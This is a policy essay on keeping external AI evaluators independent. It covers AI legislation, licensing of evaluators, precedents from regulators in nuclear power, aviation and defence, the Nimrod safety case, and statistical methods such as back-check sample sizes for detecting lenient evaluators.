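Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. This last rule keeps the company from learning the test questions or what the evaluators are looking for. None of the listed qualifications concerns who pays the evaluator.

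A company can go without an outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. One example the code gives of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days. A company that offers poor terms could easily meet this condition, because good evaluators might turn it down.

American state laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer must publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the extent to which they were involved in assessing each new model. It can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes an approach similar to SB 53 and is due to take effect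 in January 2027.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed turning these state laws into a federal one and then barring states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

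The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July, has the most detailed rules for evaluators. It would create two kinds of evaluator. The first would audit each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if, over 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These auditors would need relevant experience but no licence. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

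Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". These evaluators would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator lost its independence, seriously breached its plan or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete.

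An evaluator could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report faults, but they might report every conceivable fault and recommend every conceivable remedy, making the important warnings hard to find.

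Several provisions deal with problems that existing AI evaluations have left open, and they would create powers that METR does not have at Anthropic. At least every six months, the evaluator would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and it would have to disclose any limits on its access. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain the redactions. State and federal officials could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary could read the hidden passage before ruling on it. The Under Secretary could also order back-checks, in which another assessment reproduces or validates an earlier one.

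The bill still lets the developer choose its evaluator from a list of licensed ones, and presumably the developer also pays the evaluator. A developer could therefore replace a critical evaluator with a more lenient licensed one. The bill bans fees that depend on results for the annual auditors, but leaves the equivalent rule for licensed evaluators to later regulations.

A much shorter set of rules appears in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results.

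| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for evaluators | licence, for work on the very largest developers | registration |
| Test of independence | the Under Secretary must find it before granting a licence | pay may not depend on results |
| Reporting an imminent danger | within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion | within 72 hours of finishing the assessment |
| Stopping a model | the Commerce Secretary can issue an order, which courts can review | the government must persuade a court |

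The difference in the third row could matter a lot. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger in the second week of a three-month assessment would have to report it within days. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour reporting period would start only when the assessment ended.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates made similar objections.

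### Whether to license evaluators

The best argument for licensing is that developers cannot be trusted to reject a weak evaluator, and outsiders often cannot recognise one. The White House deadline gives companies a reason to hire an auditor quickly, and a consultancy with no record in AI safety could offer a cheap report. A licensing office could refuse such a firm a licence before it misled anybody. DeFond and Lennox's study suggests that registration and inspection drove weak accountants out of the market, and that companies got better audits afterwards.

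A licence also gives evaluators something to lose, because an evaluator that buried a finding for one developer could lose its work with all the largest developers at once, even if the others wanted to keep it. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing research institute that Miles Brundage runs, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

But the bill weakens another deterrent, the threat of lawsuits. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed evaluator unless they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An evaluator that had merely been negligent, as the French courts found TÜV Rheinland had been, would owe them nothing. Some protection is reasonable, since no small nonprofit could pay for a disaster that cost billions, and few insurers would cover one. Brundage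 and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practice, and only if victims still have someone to sue. A cap on damages would protect evaluators from ruin while still making them pay for carelessness.

Opponents of licensing worry that it would protect existing evaluators. An evaluator with a policy team and years of developer contacts can write a long application more easily than three researchers with a new method. Licensed evaluators would also have a commercial reason to argue for difficult entry requirements. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by letting licensed evaluators subcontract to specialists, who would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules, but a small group would still have to persuade an established competitor to hire it. The Act also requires an annual report from the Government Accountability Office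 on barriers to entry and on whether evaluators are really independent.

The threat to revoke a licence is less credible when there are few licensed evaluators. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, American prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because they feared losing another giant firm. An AI licensing office with three licensed evaluators would face the same difficulty.

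Licensing could also lock in testing methods too early. The Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. If the science isn't advanced enough for that, as Britain's AI Security Institute thought, an honest official might have to refuse every applicant, while a less careful one might approve plans that only look thorough. The bill also defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Evaluators who know how to test for biological dangers have no special skill in estimating a model's economic benefits or deciding how many deaths those benefits would justify.

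The rules could also come late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a new office could meet that deadline, because the government would first have to find and appoint its head. The essay favors building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has staff.

A delay in licensing evaluators would not produce a queue like the one for medical devices. A device maker cannot sell without a certificate, but the FRONTIER Act does not require an evaluator's approval before release. Its duty to hire a licensed evaluator would start only a year after the first evaluator with spare capacity got its licence. There would also be far fewer assessments, only 12 a year for six very large developers with two reports each. A slow office would instead harm the public, because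 the largest developers could continue without a licensed evaluator for as long as the office took.

States could not fill the gap. The July bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers about third-party auditing of catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If the federal rules turned out badly, nobody could compare them with a state's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Those whistleblowers would presumably include an evaluator's employee whose manager had softened a report.

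Much of the disagreement is about what a licence should certify. An official can already check who funds an evaluator, whether its staff own shares in a developer and whether its contract lets it publish, but nobody can yet check with much confidence whether its tests would catch a deceptive model. The first licences could therefore require independence, security and relevant skills, and let evaluators choose their own methods as long as they publish them. New groups could get a provisional licence for one specialty and earn a full one after inspectors had reviewed a few of their reports. This would exclude the evaluators with the worst conflicts of interest without forcing the government to choose the right test for AI in 2027.

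It would not exclude an independent evaluator who does bad work. For that, the licensing office would have to inspect finished evaluations and publish its findings, as the PCAOB does, and evidence from auditing suggests that this is the more valuable part of its work. The office would also need enough evaluators to be able to suspend one. Until then, fines and published criticism are more credible penalties than revocation.

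The FRONTIER Act's text may change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full bill later, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress does not pass the Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

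## Protect government evaluators from their own governments

A government evaluator depends on its own government for funding, though it does not need the developer's money. A minister may appoint and dismiss its head, set its budget and approve what it publishes. The same minister may want the industry to grow, in which case an unfavorable report embarrasses the government as well as the company.

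### Agencies that promoted what they inspected

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and for making sure the stations were safe. The same commissioners directed both efforts. The staff who licensed reactors relied on the division that developed new ones for much of their safety research.

The conflict became public over emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe bursts. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that the water might not reach the core. The commission had dozens of licence applications waiting, and it issued interim rules that let licensing continue. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind those rules.

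In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress found that separating licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission's other work was in the public interest. The act abolished the commission and made a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for safety. Reactor development went to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from its predecessor.

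Offshore oil had a similar arrangement until 2010. The Minerals Management Service, in the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. The leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and its well leaked oil for 87 days. In 2011 the national commission that investigated the disaster found that demand for revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often led the service to put leasing ahead of safety.

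Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service's break-up within a month of the explosion. By October 2011, separate offices collected the money, managed the leases and inspected the rigs. All stayed in the Department of the Interior, although the investigators had wanted a more independent safety agency whose head served a fixed term. Because Salazar made the split by order, any later secretary could reverse it without asking Congress.

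Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the two. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all the plant's power. The agency had not made TEPCO act. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

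A new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The prime minister appoints its five members to five-year terms with parliament's consent and may dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. A "no-return rule" bars staff, with some exceptions, from going back to offices that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to worry about offending a future boss.

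The new authority has shown that it can make unwelcome decisions. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart, its first such refusal, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But in 2022 its officials admitted that they had met privately with the economy ministry about letting old reactors run longer, before the authority's five members had taken up the subject.

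These investigators all started from a failure or a public dispute, and nobody has counted the agencies that combined both roles and inspected well. Separation also distances inspectors from the people who develop the technology, who often understand it best. But the conflict is hard to manage inside one agency, because whoever finds a serious fault has to report it to a boss who will also have to answer for the delay it causes.

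### Why the accident board left its department

Congress gave its clearest explanation for separating an evaluator in 1974, when it moved the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, out of the Department of Transportation. The board had been in the department since 1967, alongside the agencies that write the safety rules, including the FAA.

In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing an order. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, killing all 346 people aboard. A board that investigates such accidents has to be able to criticise the FAA. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 states that no agency can properly do this work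 "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other department".

The board's legislation contains most of the tools that lawmakers use to protect an evaluator. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so disagreement with a report is not grounds for removal. When the board asks the White House for money, it must send Congress a copy of the request at the same time, and no official may insist on reviewing the request first. The board also publishes its own findings.

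It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The transport secretary must reply to each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This leaves the decision with a politician but makes it difficult to ignore the evidence quietly.

The tools depend on one another. A fixed term gives a director little protection if the president can end it at any time, and a director who cannot be fired may still have no staff. Since 2025 the US government has weakened both kinds of protection.

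### The nuclear regulator and Trump v. Slaughter

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation and reorganise its staff. He argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without properly considering the drawbacks of such caution. He noted that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He also set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

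Both parties had complained about slow licensing, and in 2024 Congress had told the NRC to work more efficiently. But a target for the industry's growth comes close to promoting the industry, a job Congress took away from the safety regulator in 1974. The deadlines also carry a risk seen in fee-funded drug regulation, where many approvals came just before the agency's time ran out.

Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders row in the same direction. Trump had also removed Alvin Brown, vice chair of the transport accident board, in May.

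The question whether a president may do this reached the Supreme Court in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only on the same three grounds that apply to members of the accident board.

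On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. According to the Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. The NRC licenses reactors and fines their owners, so its commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection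 from such removal.

The Supreme Court left room for an exception for offices that use no executive power. The accident board has a better claim to this exception because it mainly investigates and recommends. But it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and a court might treat that as executive power. This is a reason to separate AI testing from enforcement. An evaluator that only tested models and published the results might be able to keep a legal protection that a licensing office could not.

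On the same day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, an AI institute founded in 2023 could hardly claim a comparable history.

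Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, or require a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. That would be a particular problem for an evaluator, because if its board needed three members to approve a report, a president could block the report by dismissing enough members and leaving their seats empty.

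### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

A government can also weaken an evaluator without changing its legal status. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

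In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and said this work made it harder to deploy weapons quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also ended all contractor support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put at 100 to 200 people.

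*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth with more of GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, a larger drop than the headcount suggests, presumably because many posts had been vacant. The list of weapons programmes under oversight had shrunk from 265 to 173.

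Before the cuts, the office had about one person for each programme, counting contractors. Now 46 people cover 173 programmes, or nearly four each. Some staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in areas they did not know well. For about two months they also lacked access to test data that a contractor had managed. GAO warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults.

The cuts also removed senior civilians whose rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

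After the cuts, the director still had a legal duty to report to Congress, but that duty is worth less if the office has too few staff to find problems. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to Senator Warren's office, by May 2026 the Pentagon had neither justified the cuts nor supplied the analysis of their effects that Congress had ordered. A legal minimum number of staff would be harder to evade than a requirement to request "sufficient" money.

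Hegseth could not stop GAO from publishing its criticism because he controls neither its staff nor its budget.

### The British and American AI institutes

Neither of the two best-known government AI evaluators has even the legal protection of the Pentagon's test office.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST |
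| Legal basis | no law of its own | no law of its own, though bills are before Congress |
| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary |
| Yearly budget | about £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Publication | publishes research and test results | officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause reports on models |

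The loan explains why comparisons of the two budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and finds that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

Both departments also promote AI. When the British institute changed its name, ministers said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, they promoted AI as a source of economic growth and described a new partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

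The American center's mission combines the two roles more openly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The center evaluates risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works for American dominance of international standards. The same official might therefore document a dangerous weakness in an American model and try to persuade a foreign government not to regulate it.

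The center took its present name in autumn 2026. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the president's wider effort to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The renaming shows how easily the White House can change an office that is not established by law, though a new name does not prevent honest testing.

The center's leadership has been unstable. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that the administration had ousted Collin Burns in April, four days after he became director. Many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a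 web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

The pause in publication followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, which required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of these results secret, because a detailed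 account of what a model can break into would help attackers.

Criticism of the pause came from both parties. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Budd supported the NSA's role but asked that the center be allowed to publish its findings where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that publishing helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The center has not stopped publishing altogether, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had. Since June NIST has listed assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the last done jointly with the British institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) contains draft guidance, issued for comment, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But an American official risks little by publishing the faults of a Chinese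 model. A critical report on a leading American model would be better evidence that the center is free to publish.

A small budget also makes the center depend on private companies. It developed its first benchmark with Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark's 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale built the test. Meta, a developer the center might need to evaluate, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, after the partnership began. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced the questions, but with more staff the center could write its own.

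The British institute has so far kept more influence and more freedom to publish than the American center. Transformer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several weaknesses in models released in 2026, and credited the center with none. This comparison may be unfair to the Americans, because some government tests are secret and companies' documents don't record them all. The British institute's position depends on ministers who value it. A new government could cut its budget or merge it with another office without a new law.

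Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to give the American center a legal basis. The bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A legal basis would make the center harder to abolish. But the Pentagon's test office has had one since 1983 and still lost half its staff in 2025, so the bill would also need to protect the center's budget and require it to publish.

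### The case for political control

Evaluators make some choices that voters should be able to influence. Deciding how much risk is acceptable means weighing possible deaths against cheaper electricity or better medicine, and technical knowledge alone cannot settle how to do that. An overcautious nuclear regulator may keep coal plants running, and voters cannot remove its commissioners.

The majority in Slaughter made a constitutional version of this argument. If officials answer to the president, and the president answers to the people, voters know whom to blame. It also said that officials whom Congress frees from the president often come under Congress's influence instead.

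Political control may also give an evaluator more influence. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing the American center closer to Trump could raise its profile and perhaps its funding. According to Transformer, the center was only marginally involved when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and nobody in government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This gives the institute access to the top of government, but it may make her reluctant to publish something that embarrasses the prime minister.

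These are good arguments for letting elected politicians decide what to do about a risk, but much weaker ones for letting them change or hide what an evaluator found. An election cannot settle whether a model in a test helped untrained people make a toxin. The Court's own argument also depends on voters knowing enough to judge the president, which they cannot do if the president can suppress the report.

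A workable division of responsibilities would let a minister decide which risks matter most and how to respond to findings, while the evaluator chose its methods and published its results. The minister could reject a recommendation but would have to explain why within 90 days, as the American transport secretary does. The evaluator could send secret details to the minister and a legislative committee at the same time, and write a summary for the public.

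Britain could give its government evaluators the same protections as its National Audit Office, which examines government spending. The head of that office serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament request it. A commission of members of Parliament, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget.

In the United States, Congress could place an AI evaluator in the legislative branch alongside GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. This would largely avoid the problem that Slaughter created. The evaluator could test models and publish the results, but it could not license or punish developers, and companies might refuse to give it their unreleased models. It would also depend on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though the cut did not become law.

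Evaluators in different countries can protect one another too. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, so each saw the evidence. If one government told its institute to keep quiet about a joint test, the other institute could still publish, unless their agreement required both to consent.

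## Watch for erosion and measure it

Evaluators usually lose their independence through a series of small concessions, each made for a sensible reason, rather than in one decision that an outsider could point to. The client is busy, so testing takes nine weeks this year instead of ten. A finding touches on a trade secret, so the evaluator leaves it out of the public report. If the client cuts testing time by 10% at every renewal, 59% remains after five renewals, though nobody proposed a cut that large. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's certification engineers also lost independence through budgets and reorganisations that looked ordinary at the time.

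The people involved tend to compare each step with the previous one, so they may not notice how far they have moved. Vaughan, the sociologist who studied NASA's overseers, called a similar process the "normalisation of deviance". Rae and Alexander (2017) explain in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* that once people have absorbed a warning into their routine, later warnings of the same kind no longer stand out. To notice the change, an outsider needs a record of the original terms and some figures to compare from year to year.

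### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had touched a pipe that was at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, explained that the crew could not reach the fire, which started in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

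Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The armed forces had a good chance to find the danger, because regulations introduced in September 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case covering anything that could destroy it.

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of this work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed BAE and completed the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The government had created QinetiQ in 2001 to privatise most of the work of its defence research agency. According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the ministry set up a "Compliance Regime" to protect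 the independence of the company's advice. RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq* questioned whether a commercial company that often joined consortia bidding for defence work could still give independent advice and be seen to do so.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

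QinetiQ should have checked that BAE had rated the risks properly and supplied evidence that it had reduced them. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. Its representatives asked no intelligent questions at meetings. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

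The project team did not read the reports carefully either, and it had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. It signed off BAE's work, dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Anyone who later looked up the safety case would have found that the manufacturer, the customer and an independent adviser had all accepted it, and could reasonably have assumed that at least one of the three had checked the dangerous parts. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

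The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He did not accuse QinetiQ of taking a bribe or obeying an order to approve the aircraft. The people at the Nimrods' home base knew most about how the aircraft leaked and aged, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

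Rae and Alexander use "probative blindness" to describe safety work that makes people more confident than their knowledge of real problems justifies. QinetiQ's approval is an extreme example, because it added confidence but no knowledge. An outsider could have exposed this by asking QinetiQ how many of BAE's hazard ratings it had checked and how many it had disagreed with. Inspecting only the procedure might have found nothing wrong, since the meetings took place and people signed the forms. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

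BAE accepted responsibility for failings in its work and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). QinetiQ had Sir Robert Nelson review the criticisms and then created the post of Group Safety Director, according to GovConWire (2010). Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases under an independent regulator, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. People who know a system well can write a better safety case than a distant consultant can, but someone else still has to challenge it.

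### Results that cluster just inside a limit

An outsider with enough test results can look for signs of leniency without access to the evaluator's internal workings. A simple check is to count the results just above and just below a limit. Without manipulation, the two counts should usually be similar. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories they audited reported far too many readings just below the pollution limit.

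This only works with many results. Of ten results near the limit, eight or more will fall on the passing side by chance about 5% of the time. With 40, the chance of 32 or more is below one in 10,000, though the proportion is the same. Most AI evaluations produce too few pass-or-fail results for this, unless someone combines the results of many tests.

Clustering can also have an innocent explanation. A factory may treat its waste water only until it just meets the limit, because further treatment costs money. An AI developer may likewise stop strengthening safeguards once its system just passes. Repeating the tests that products only just passed helps to tell the explanations apart, because a product that engineers have adjusted to meet the limit will usually pass again.

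### Pass rates that rise with competition

Evaluators who compete for customers may pass more products to keep those customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Many stations also repaired cars, and they lost repair business when these owners left. Servicing and repairing one popular model cost more than $2,200 a year.

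The researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station, about two city blocks. After they allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year, each extra station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned slightly more than one failure in 100 into a pass.

Pass rates might have been higher in areas with many stations because the cars there were in better condition, or because stations learned tricks from their neighbours. To test the second explanation, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely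 to switch stations, and more effect for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. New stations, which still had to find customers, responded to competition more than established ones.

The stations weren't placed at random, so unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods may remain. But the higher pass rates appeared mainly where a station could gain by being lenient, a pattern that the condition of the cars doesn't easily explain. AI has too few evaluators for a comparison like this. If licensing or the White House deadlines attract more evaluators, a regulator could start by checking new ones with unusually high pass rates.

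### How many back-checks are enough

Back-checks give more direct evidence. Suppose a fraction *f* of an evaluator's passes are false, and somebody back-checks *n* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one false pass is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 10% of passes are false, 29 back-checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one false pass. Reaching the same chance takes 59 back-checks if 5% are false and 299 if 1% are false. With a 5% rate, 20 back-checks give a chance of about 64%.

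These figures assume that the evaluator cannot predict which passes will be checked and that the second evaluator recognises every false pass. If the second evaluator recognises only 70% of them and 10% of passes are false, 29 back-checks have an 88% chance of catching at least one, and it takes 42 to reach 95%. Finding no false passes in 29 back-checks does not prove that there are none, because an evaluator with 10% false passes would get that result about one time in 20.

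A disagreement does not prove that the first evaluator was lenient, because AI models do not always give the same answer twice. If a back-check wrongly contradicted a correct pass 2% of the time, back-checking 29 passes from a perfect evaluator would produce at least one disagreement 44% of the time.

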